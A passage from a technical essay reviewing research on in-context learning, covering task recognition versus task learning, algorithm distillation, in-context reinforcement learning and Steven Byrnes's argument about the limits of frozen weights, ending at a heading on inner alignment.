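Here $d$ is a distance between predictions. The result is 0 for a network that predicts exactly like $G$ and 1 for one that predicts exactly like $M$. In all three settings, networks trained on more tasks predicted less like $M$ and more like $G$. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks' predictions started close to $G$'s and drifted to $M$'s during training, much like the fading of in-context learning described earlier.

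A network can resemble $G$ even though $M$ has the lower loss on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. $G$ needs one counting rule however many urns there are, whereas $M$ has to store every urn. They assume that training favours simple solutions at first and shifts to more complex ones only as evidence builds up that they fit better.

Suppose, for illustration, that memorising saves a hundredth of a bit per training sequence, and that storing the urns takes 1,000 bits more than storing the counting rule. The savings then match the extra storage after 100,000 sequences. With twice as many urns, the extra storage doubles. The saving per sequence also shrinks, because a larger set of urns resembles the full range more closely. If that saving halves, it takes 400,000 sequences to make up for the extra storage. Wurgaft and colleagues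 predicted and found this sort of pattern, in which the time a network takes to switch to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

Their model has three adjustable parameters. Once fitted to some training conditions, it predicted the networks' outputs under others almost perfectly, without using the networks' weights. It treats a network's forecast as a weighted average of $M$ and $G$. In the coin case, a network halfway between them would forecast 0.72 after three heads in four flips. The question of whether such a network recognises or learns has no yes-or-no answer, at least as far as its behaviour goes.

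### Separate circuits for the two

The division between recognising a task and learning one can be sharper inside the network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences like Demski's weather, in which each day depends on the day before, but with ten kinds of weather. Such a process is a Markov chain, fully described by a table of 100 probabilities. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ fixed chains.

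A network can predict these sequences in two good ways. Suppose it has seen A B A B A C A. It can look up what followed the earlier As, which was B twice and C once, and estimate the next symbol from that. This works for any chain but needs a long sequence. Or it can work out which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored table. This needs fewer symbols but fails on a new chain.

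Gibson and colleagues traced a different circuit for each. For the look-up, the first attention layer attaches to every symbol a record of the one before it. The second finds the places where that record matches the current symbol and reads off what came next. Researchers call this an induction head. For recognition, the network turns each neighbouring pair into a list of numbers, averages the lists over the whole sequence, and decodes the average together with the current symbol:

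$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a "task vector", and the function $\psi$, stored in the weights, turns it into a forecast.

To test this interpretation, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the table of the chain the vector came from. Simple decoders trained on the vectors recovered the probability of each stored chain better than they recovered the chain's statistics. The context here therefore does little more than select a table stored in the weights, which makes this a clear case of task recognition.

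The circuit a network ends up with depends on $K$. Below about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never learned to handle new ones. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, it acquired the induction head first, then switched to memorising with enough training. Above 7,000, the researchers expect the network to keep the induction head indefinitely.

The lower threshold seems to arise because whichever circuit predicts well first leaves less error for training the other. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorising by feeding in the identity of the chain, it rose tenfold. They also trained 64 networks with different starting weights on the same 94 chains, a number near the threshold. Some formed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Training data alone therefore doesn't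 always determine whether a network can learn new tasks.

The upper threshold looks like a limit on storage. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one decoder layer cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten.

The recognition circuit can both recognise familiar tasks and learn new ones. When its task vector could hold about 100 numbers, enough for a whole table, and there were enough training chains, the stripped-down version predicted new chains nearly as well as the ideal generalising predictor, though it had no induction head. With few training chains, it went back to distinguishing between stored chains, even with a task vector of the same size. An experimenter who finds a task vector in a network therefore still has to test the network on new tasks.

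### Unknown letters and known rules

New Markov chains differ from old ones only in their transition probabilities. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-layer transformer on a harder kind of new task. Each sequence contained up to 200 equations such as "kp = k", in which the letters stood for elements of small mathematical groups. The assignment of letters to elements changed with every sequence, so the model could not store a fixed meaning for "k" in its weights.

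A group is a set with an associative operation, meaning that $(ab)c=a(bc)$. One element, the identity, leaves every other unchanged, and no result appears twice in the same row or column of the operation's table. With these rules, one can work out unseen equations from known ones. In a group with the three elements k, m and p, the equation kp = k shows that p is the identity, so mp = m. If kk = m as well, then km must be p, the only element left for k's row.

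The network was nearly perfect on equations that did not appear in the sequence in either order, and also on eight-element groups that the researchers had left out of training.

Todd and colleagues built sequences that one particular rule could solve, and used them to work out how the network did this. Given 50 equations, it answered 99% of the questions that needed the identity and 97% of those that needed elimination, but only 60% of those where it had to chain equations by associativity. When an equation or its mirror image was available to copy, a single attention head did most of the copying. So the network uses a few methods that each solve only some of the questions, but it applies them to letters whose meaning it has to get from the context.

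The model did well on semigroups, which keep associativity but may lack an identity, and worse on quasigroups, which keep the rule against repeated answers but may not be associative. Its performance collapsed on magmas, where the table need not follow any rule. This shouldn't count against the model, because the visible entries in a randomly filled table carry no information about the hidden ones, so no learner could do better than guess.

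Whether this is task learning depends on what counts as the task. The network gets the new table from the context, but it couldn't fill the gaps without the rules that every group obeys, which it learned in training.

### Wrong labels and odd sums

With language models, nobody controls the training tasks, so researchers have had to find out indirectly what the examples in a prompt contribute. In 2022 Min and colleagues gave models classification examples with random labels. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random. A learner that took its rule from these examples would be guessing, but the models often still classified new reviews correctly. Apparently the examples helped them recognise the task, and the rule for doing it was already in their weights.

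In 2023, Pan and colleagues called the two contributions "task recognition" and "task learning". *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) takes a position between two views then current. Xie and colleagues had likened in-context learning to a general-purpose learning algorithm, whereas Min and colleagues held that models don't learn from the examples how inputs relate to labels. Scale also matters. Other work from 2023 found that small models depend heavily on the ordinary meanings of the labels, while large ones can cope with labels unrelated to the inputs.

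An ordinary task can involve both recognition and learning, as an example from *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) suggests. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model answers 12. Recognising addition alone would give 11, and a model with no arithmetic in its weights could hardly get to 12 from two examples. The model seems to have recognised addition and learned to add the extra 1, or perhaps it recognised "arithmetic with a twist", a kind of puzzle that is fairly common in training text.

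### In-context learning by the standards of learning theory

One could avoid these puzzles by starting from a formal definition of learning. The usual one in computer science is Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires a learner's error to be small with high probability. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) adapted this definition to frozen models by requiring the same model to do well on a whole collection of tasks. It concluded from a theoretical analysis that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

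A larger experimental answer comes from de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. Let $c$ be the true rule, which assigns 0 or 1 to every input $x$. The error of a learner $f$ on a data set $D$ is the share of items it gets wrong:

$$\text{error}(f,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf 1\,[f(x)\neq c(x)]$$

The learner sees examples drawn from a distribution $P$. It has learned $c$ if, for test data $E$ drawn from any distribution $Q$ over the same inputs,

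$$\Pr\,[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon]\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are tolerances below one half. The definition puts no conditions on how the learner works, so a frozen model together with the examples in its prompt can qualify. De Wynter therefore holds that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, and that only experiments can show how well it works.

This definition is stricter than standard PAC learning, which tests a learner on the distribution its examples came from, because the learner must also cope with any other distribution. If $P$ never produces strings longer than ten symbols, the examples don't determine the rule for longer ones, so a learner can get those right only by luck or by already favouring the right kind of rule.

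De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, using invented alphabets and as little ordinary language as possible. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter flipped 5% of the labels to guard against memorised answers, so a model that had fully learned a task would score 95%. The table shows the best average accuracy over the models, next to the best result from three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network) where de Wynter tried them.

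| Task | Models, % | Conventional method, % |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain a fixed pattern? | 94 | 87 |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | – |
| Do a vending machine's transactions give the stated balance? | 81 | 84 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 95 |
| Do these moves join two pieces of a maze path? | 77 | – |
| Does a series of stack operations give this string? | 73 | 72 |
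| Do these moves solve a maze? | 63 | – |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 | 72 |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16 | – |

The models did best with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually put in a prompt. With enough examples, instructions made of random words worked about as well as sensible ones. This is some evidence for learning, since random words don't identify a task.

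Accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can check a string for a pattern or a route through a maze, yet the models' scores on these two tasks differed by 31 points. Accuracy also fell as the test items became less like the examples. It fell most steeply when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, though such prompts also gave the best results on four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that the models picked up statistical regularities of the prompt more than the rule behind them, and that in-context learning is real but not robust.

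The evidence on both sides is somewhat weaker than that. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and with two examples and no instructions some average scores fell to 9%, when guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50%. Part of the later improvement must therefore come from models working out what answer format to use. The conventional methods had 2,000 training examples against at most 100 in a prompt, which makes their wins less impressive. On every task except the one about zeros, the conventional methods also got worse as the test items became less like the training data, so by this definition many ordinary learning algorithms don't learn robustly either.

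In one side experiment, GPT-4o did as well as before or better when every example in the prompt had a negative label. This suggests recognition, because such examples never show what a positive case looks like. The rule presumably came from the descriptions in many of the prompts or from tasks stored in the weights.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain brittle and uneven.

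### Copying words that nobody would write

Experimenters can also reduce the chance of memorised answers by using text that is very unlikely to exist anywhere else. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) prompted the Pythia models with random words. In one test, the model reads "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids" and should continue with "node". In other tests, the random words in the middle of the pattern change each time it appears, or the model has to give the word at a certain position in a list.

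The models could follow patterns in such sequences, so they weren't just repeating training text. But they did worse when the patterns consisted of rarer words, whereas a textbook algorithm would copy rare and common words equally well. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm.

The first half of that conclusion seems safer than the second. A network represents rare words less precisely because it has trained on them less, and even a general copying rule will make mistakes if its inputs are imprecise. To tell whether the rule is narrow or the inputs are imprecise, one would have to intervene on the copying circuit itself.

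Niu and colleagues also tested whether context can override stored facts. In the prompt, Canada and Germany swap capitals, and Canada's becomes Berlin. The model has to give Germany's new capital as "Ottawa", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. This requires combining a stored fact with a rule from the context, so neither recognition nor learning alone describes the process well.

### New knowledge in long documents

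Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a benchmark that is closer to what people want models to learn at work than random words and toy grammars are. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 documents that experts wrote or chose because models wouldn't know their contents, including the legal system of a fictional country, manuals for invented products and records of experiments. Without the documents, the model they tested solved under 1% of the tasks, so nearly every task it solved with them depended on their contents.

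The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The models did worst at finding laws in data or working inside simulated environments, where the average was 11.8%. They did better at applying rules stated in the document. This fits the idea that models are better at using a new rule than at discovering one. One exception is that GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall score.

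A low score here doesn't mean that a model took nothing from the context, because a solution counts only if it meets every one of its criteria, about 17 per task on average. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 92%, it would still solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Over a third of GPT-5.1's failures also involved a wrong format. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro had to write instructions for a delivery drone from an invented manual. It had plainly taken something from the manual, since it correctly refused to use a command that the manual didn't contain, but it left out the required request for airspace.

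All ten models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. A newer companion benchmark, CL-bench Life, uses messy material such as group chats and activity logs. According to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, GPT-5.5 scored highest on it, at 22.2%. Because the material is harder, comparing the two figures doesn't show whether models have improved.

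CL-bench also tests something slightly different from the reach of a learning algorithm. Dou and colleagues point out that the model uses its own reasoning to apply the new knowledge in the documents. Similarly, a lawyer who reads a foreign statute learns its contents using an existing skill at reading statutes.

### Why the boundary is a matter of degree

The number of possible tasks gives a rough measure of how much information the context must supply. Picking one of 94 equally likely Markov chains takes 6.6 bits. Picking a secret code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another takes 88 bits, because there are about $4\times10^{26}$ such codes. No network could store them all separately, so a model that decodes a new code must build it from the context rather than recognise a stored one.

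But it may well have recognised that the text was in a letter code. A few lines of text are enough to identify the code only if the search has been narrowed in this way. A learner that considered every possible way of turning one text into another would learn nothing about the next case from its examples, like the algebra network given a random table. Every learner needs some assumptions from outside its data, so the weights will always contribute something, and the question is how specific their contribution is.

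Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues that frozen weights limit how far a system can build new concepts on top of one another. This would limit what inner adaptation can achieve, however broad the training. The experiments above don't test this claim, because they all finish within a single context and mostly combine concepts the network already has.

How well a model learns a task in context depends on the examples as well as the weights. *BDH-CQ* (2026) tested a recurrent model on small puzzles that each define their own rules through examples. The model applied new colour-for-colour codes correctly in all 96 tests. When it had to put eight items in order after seeing only shorter examples, it got none of 24 right. With one eight-item example added, it got 12 of the same 24 right. The weights and test items hadn't changed, so the first result alone would have underestimated what the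 model could learn.

A curve showing how performance falls as tasks move away from those in training would be more informative, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) recommends studying that relationship. Researchers can set the distance themselves when the tasks use Markov chains or groups. For a language model, they first have to find out what its training text contained, which only the developers can do for the largest models.

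## Whether a network can learn to learn by imitating a learner

The recurrent agents of 2016 acquired their way of learning unfamiliar tasks from reward, because their outer learner favoured whatever earned the most over a whole episode. A network might also acquire a way of learning by training to imitate records of another system learning. Language models spend most of their training imitating text, so it matters whether imitation can pass on a way of learning or only what the writers had already learned.

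### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on the records of other agents' training. They ran an ordinary RL algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved everything each agent observed, did and received, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. The transformer then learned to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

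$$L(w)=-\sum_n\sum_t \log P_w\bigl(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\bigr)$$

where $n$ numbers the records, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step.

This loss doesn't reward the transformer for doing well. But the agents in the records improve over time, so the best guess about an agent's next action is often a slightly better action than its recent ones. On a new task, the researchers freeze the weights, start with an empty context and let the transformer carry out its own predictions. Its actions and their rewards fill the context, and if it keeps predicting better actions from that history, its performance improves.

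Most of the tests required the agent to find hidden locations. In Dark Room, the agent starts each 20-step episode in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid, sees only its own coordinates, and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on an invisible goal square. The goal stays in the same place across episodes. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations appeared in training. In Watermaze, the agent looks for a hidden platform in a 3D arena, using only images.

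The transformer improved from episode to episode in all four environments. In the Dark tasks it did as well as a meta-RL agent that used Duan and colleagues' design and had trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of such an agent. It needed a context of about one episode to improve, and two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. A transformer trained the same way on expert play alone failed to learn in most of these environments.

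The transformer also learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithm it had copied, although that algorithm ended up slightly better. In the Dark tasks, this happened because the original algorithm ran 100 copies of an agent at once and pooled their experience. Each saved record contains only one copy's episodes, but that copy improved by learning from all 100, so a transformer that imitates the record accurately improves much faster per episode. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speed-up from a single agent by keeping only every tenth episode of its record.

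In another experiment, the transformer learned to imitate UCB on ten-armed bandits in which the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. The researchers then tested it on bandits that favoured even-numbered arms 95% of the time. It still did nearly as well as UCB, and better than the meta-RL agents. An agent trained on reward benefits from favouring odd arms during training. UCB chooses each arm using only the pulls and rewards so far, so a network trained to predict its choices gains nothing from favouring odd arms. This is probably the paper's best evidence that imitation can pass on a rule for learning, though UCB is a very simple rule.

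### Going back to where the reward was

Some readers took the paper as evidence that a network had learned a general RL algorithm, and was perhaps the first mesa-optimizer found outside theory. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, disagreed. Dark Room's 81 tasks differ only in which square is the goal, so one successful episode in the context is enough to identify the task. The agent can wander until it gets a reward, then play perfectly by returning to the square where it last got one. Marks suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this rule, along with a tendency to play badly when its context looked like a beginner's play.

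The rule only requires memory of one successful episode, which fits the finding that improvement appeared once the context was about one episode long. Key-to-Door requires remembering two places, but otherwise much the same rule would work.

Marks's explanation for why the transformer trained on expert play failed is that experts reach the goal in every episode, so their records never show what to do after a failure. The rewards in them carry almost no information. A transformer trained on such records probably picks some square, walks there, gets nothing, and walks there again in the next episode. On this view, the training data have to include failures but not learning. Without this explanation, the result would seem to count against Marks, because the transformer had the same design and also saw several episodes at a time, so it appeared to lack only the example of a learner.

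Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, produced good evidence for this by removing the learner from the training data. They took a program that knew where the goal was, made it act completely at random at first, and gradually reduced the randomness. The program never learned anything, but a transformer trained on records of its behavior could still find new goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door, so the transformer can't have copied its method from a learning algorithm.

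Marks also said that if an agent trained on Dark Room could learn a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes, that would be strong evidence of a fairly general RL algorithm.

### Does the student get past its teacher?

Steven Byrnes proposed a test that needs only one environment. The experimenter stops recording the teacher long before it finishes learning, trains a student on the record, and then keeps running the student in the same environment. If the student has acquired a learning algorithm, it should keep improving as the teacher would have, and find strategies that appear nowhere in the record. A student that has acquired only what the teacher knew should level off at about the performance the teacher had reached when the recording stopped.

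A student can learn faster than its teacher and still fail Byrnes's test. Someone who watches a friend spend an evening on a chess puzzle can then solve that puzzle in seconds without having become better at chess puzzles in general. When Byrnes raised the test in an online discussion, a defender of in-context RL pointed to a graph in which a student outscored its teacher, but later conceded that the student had probably trained on later and better episodes than the graph showed.

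Laskin and colleagues' results can't settle the matter, because they ran the original algorithms until they had finished learning. Zisman and colleagues came closer with a second set of experiments in which they never removed the randomness completely, so the program's best play in Dark Room reached only 40% of the optimum. The student averaged a reward of 14.08 per episode there, against 6.36 for the best play in its data. It scored 1.74 against 1.0 in Key-to-Door and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze.

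The student clearly outperformed its training data, but it may not have discovered anything. If the program makes the right move half the time and otherwise picks one of the five possible actions at random, the right move comes up 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A student that always made the most common move would walk straight to the goal. Marks's rule would also beat this teacher, since an agent that goes directly to a remembered square and stays there gets the optimum of about 16. The Key-to-Door result is a little harder to explain this way because the noisy program rarely reached the door with the key, though it sometimes did.

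Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separated the play a network sees from the play it copies. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Chen and colleagues later tested, has to predict the best action even when the record in its context shows poor play. On ordinary bandits it explored about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, although nothing in its training asked it to explore. They also trained it on linear bandits, in which each arm $a$ has an average reward of

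$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]=\theta\cdot\phi(a)$$

The features $\phi(a)$ are the same in every task and the hidden $\theta$ varies, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. The records came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated, but the network learned to use the connection about as well as an algorithm designed to do so. It therefore outperformed the algorithm that produced its records. However, its training labels were the correct answers, computed with knowledge of each task, so it was trained on better choices than that algorithm made.

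*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of labels with far more varied tasks, which is partly what Marks asked for. It trained a network, OmniRL, on generated worlds of 16 to 128 states, in which the rewards and the effects of actions were random and the most valuable states were very hard to reach by chance. Several kinds of player produced the records, and an oracle that knew each world supplied the best action at every step. OmniRL then played games that were not in its training. The table gives its best performance, where 0% is random play and 100% is the oracle's performance, and the number of steps it took to reach it. Q-learning and PPO are conventional RL algorithms, which start from scratch.

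| Task | OmniRL | Q-learning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random worlds, 64 states | 91%, 7,700 steps | 84%, 1.1 million | 58%, 1.1 million |
| Dark Room, 10 × 10 | 92%, 2,800 | 89%, 31,100 | 92%, 15,700 |
| Frozen lake, not slippery | 99.8%, 300 | 95%, 23,600 | 97%, 18,200 |
| Frozen lake, slippery | 80%, 7,700 | 96%, 208,000 | 96%, 73,600 |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 73%, 33,000 | 90%, 2 million | 98%, 186,000 |

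OmniRL learns much faster than the conventional algorithms, and remembering one rewarded square would help it little on the pendulum task. But its performance on the slippery lake and pendulum tasks levels off well below theirs. The researchers also had to help it by dividing the pendulum's positions into 60 categories and adjusting the rewards.

Networks had to train on many different worlds to adapt well to new ones. With the same number of records, a network trained on 100 worlds reduced its prediction loss on new worlds by at most 18% as its context grew, while one trained on 10,000 worlds reduced it by 84%. Training on more worlds also made adaptation slower. On worlds from its own training set, the 100-world network needed 880 steps of context to reduce its loss by 80%, while a network trained on 128,000 worlds needed 5,200.

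OmniRL can outperform the play recorded in its context. When the researchers first gave it records of random play on the slippery lake, which succeeded 1.5% of the time, it succeeded in 54% of its first 20 episodes and 67% of episodes 180 to 200. In a low-gravity version of the pendulum, it even overtook an expert demonstrator, scoring −127 against −154. It improved with frozen weights, on tasks it had not trained on. But it acquired this ability by training on an oracle's answers, not by imitating a learner. In a presentation of this work, Wang, Shao and colleagues call Laskin and colleagues' style of distillation ineffective, and in their comparison it did much worse than OmniRL on the same data.

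*Vintix II* (2026) scales up the decision-pretrained approach and tests it on 46 new tasks from ten domains. Given a few expert demonstrations, the model reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's performance in its four best domains. Matching a demonstrator this closely on new tasks is useful, but we would expect the same from good imitation.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) provides the clearest case of a network acquiring an update rule from a teacher. Liang and Lai prove that a linear transformer block trained to mimic a teacher learns weights that carry out a standard RL update, provided that the training tasks are rich enough and training starts close enough to the solution. In their experiments, the trained networks had the predicted structure and performed well on new tasks. However, the worlds were small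 enough to describe in a table, and they chose an architecture that could represent the rule. Imitation can therefore pass on a learning rule in principle, but how complicated that rule can be is still an open question.

(A student can also overtake its teacher for reasons that have nothing to do with inner adaptation. The students in *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) trained to imitate another model on simulated household tasks, and at their peak they solved 57% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed. Their weights were still changing at the time.)

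Byrnes asked for a case of a frozen student finding a strategy that was missing from both its records and its labels, and none of these results shows one.

### Language models that learn from their own attempts

Byrnes also makes the broader claim that no kind of meta-learning, including training by reward, will produce open-ended learning. Language-model agents trained by meta-RL are therefore relevant too, though they have no teacher to surpass.

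Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each task. Its context included its earlier attempts and its written reflections on what went wrong, and its training rewarded success on later attempts too. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three, for this model and for the strongest agent trained by ordinary RL on the same number of attempts.

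| Task | Ordinary RL, first → third | Meta-RL, first → third |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 → 44.1 | 42.4 → 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 74.4 |
| Online shopping | 73.4 → 75.2 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and shopping, the meta-RL agent starts with a lower success rate than the ordinary agent and ends with a much higher one, as one would expect if it used its first attempt to explore. Some of the gain could also come from more varied play alone, because repeated attempts help even an agent that learns nothing. With a 44% chance on each of three independent attempts, such an agent would have a better than 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The ordinary agent gained little from its extra attempts because it tended to repeat itself, while Jiang and colleagues found that meta-RL kept the agent's play more varied.

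Performance also depended on what the agents carried over, which variety would not explain. Agents trained to carry over only their reflections solved 56.4% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 34.8% for agents that carried over only the raw record. On two kinds of household task left out of training, the meta-RL agent solved 81% of one and 50% of the other, while the ordinary agent solved 58% and 36%.

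Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested transfer between more distant tasks. They trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the much larger GPT-5.2 on both and clearly beat models that had trained on single attempts. *MAGE* (2026) reports that agents trained in a similar way adapt to new opponents.

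A model that gets better at Mastermind after practising Wordle has learned something more general than the rules of one game. It may be a habit of keeping track of clues and not repeating failed guesses, which would help in all seven games. Lin and colleagues limited the experiments to three attempts per game because of context length, so they couldn't show how far such learning would go with more attempts.

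### Byrnes's argument

In 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation can't produce the kind of learning that happens over a whole career or across a whole civilisation. Byrnes's examples were AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, and people, who invented language and science without anyone to copy. In these cases, new knowledge repeatedly builds on earlier new knowledge. Byrnes called this "real" continual learning, to distinguish it from keeping track of new facts.

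The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a transformer trains on the record of a network learning an Atari game by RL over a million steps. The experimenters freeze the transformer and let it continue the record.
2. To continue it correctly for millions more steps, the transformer has to reproduce what the other network's weight changes would do, using only activations.
3. An ideal imitator such as Solomonoff induction could do this, because the other network's learning algorithm is among its hypotheses. A transformer's hypotheses are limited to what its layers can compute in one pass.
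4. A long learning process is serial, meaning that each change depends on the ones before it. A pass through a transformer has only as many serial steps as it has layers.
5. So the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, with an algorithm that changes weights.

Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a small number of weight updates, as in von Oswald and colleagues' constructions, and perhaps whatever a person could learn in a minute. Byrnes also says the argument doesn't rule out superintelligent language models.

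A thought experiment illustrates the claim about serial steps. Suppose developers train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, arguing that understanding has to be in the weights. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A human student spends weeks on this, and each idea changes the student's brain before the next one arrives. The model has to work through the whole chain again for every word it writes, because reading the textbooks doesn't change its weights.

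### Replies

One reply is that a language model can spread its computation over many passes. Each word it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the result of the top layer can influence the bottom layer at the next step. A model that writes 10,000 words can therefore carry out a very long serial computation. Byrnes answered that if the model can't understand a textbook in one pass, it can't understand the same textbook with its own notes added at the end.

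The disagreement is about how much computation a good note can save a model. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to work out each new concept from the previous one. It can work through a chain of ten concepts in one pass, but not 30. Suppose it then writes a definition of the tenth concept. If it can understand that definition using ten layers, it has 90 left for the next nine concepts, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If it must work through the first ten concepts again to understand the definition, it has no layers left for new ones. Byrnes thinks no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. One critic thought such a text might exist for a near-future model, and that RL could teach models to write explanations suited to their own early layers.

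Jiang and colleagues' Sokoban result is a small example of what this critic had in mind. Training rewarded each reflection according to how well the next attempt went, and the reflections were more useful than the full record. However, the reflections were about moves in a puzzle, and the agent already had the concepts to understand them.

Another reply concerns the activations that a transformer stores for earlier words. These affect the model's next word much as weights do, so a rich enough store could in principle replace updated weights. But what layer 50 computed about an earlier word is available only to the layers above 50 when the model reads a later one. Lower layers can get it only through the written text, and a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The critic accepted that this was a bottleneck but thought models might manage despite it.

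Other participants objected to Byrnes that the limit on serial steps comes from the transformer's design rather than from imitation learning, and would be the same if the network were trained by RL or its weights were set by hand. A recurrent network has no such limit, because its state can pass through the same update any number of times. One participant trained an LSTM to imitate UCB over 50 pulls, and it kept learning successfully up to the hundredth. Byrnes agreed that a recurrent network with a very large state could in principle imitate another network's weight changes, but he did not believe that training would ever find such a solution or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute.

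This reply seems logically right to me, and Byrnes's answer to it changes the argument. The claim about serial steps is close to a theorem for a single pass, but once the model can write or has a recurrent state, the argument rests on a judgement about what training is likely to find. That judgement may be correct, and the results above are at least compatible with it, since the rules that networks have been shown to learn by imitation are all simple.

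### The proofs of autumn 2026

Byrnes supported the prediction with three observations about existing models. AI companies were spending billions of dollars a year on training data, which would be odd if models could pick up new concepts from context. Models did worse on private software projects full of unfamiliar, interlocking parts. Mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

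The last observation quickly became outdated. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an unexpectedly fast algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. The algorithm refuted a hypothesis that much of complexity theory relied on. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). Whatever the limits of in-context learning, they did not prevent AI from solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades or longer.

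These proofs don't test the prediction. The models had trained on the literature of both fields, so their weights already contained the concepts they started from, which would be missing in the linear algebra experiment. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, so some of the ideas may have been human. A model can also use a proof checker such as Lean, which certified both results, to find out whether a step is valid without understanding it deeply.

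Still, the proofs should make Byrnes's prediction seem less likely. A long proof of a new theorem needs intermediate results that appear in no textbook, and later steps have to use them correctly. If the models' weights stayed fixed while they worked, the models built on their own new results through written text, which is the kind of thing Byrnes expected to go badly. The strength of this evidence depends on how many new concepts the proofs contain, and their length is a poor guide to that. Michael Rubinstein reports in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) that the first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines, but a later one had only 76,000.

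Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. It would be awkward to run, because removing everything that depends on linear algebra would take out much of physics, statistics and computer science. A more self-contained subject, such as knot theory, would be easier to remove. Developers could then use questions that the textbooks don't answer to compare a model that had the textbooks only in its context with one that had also trained on them.

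## What the distinction changes for inner alignment

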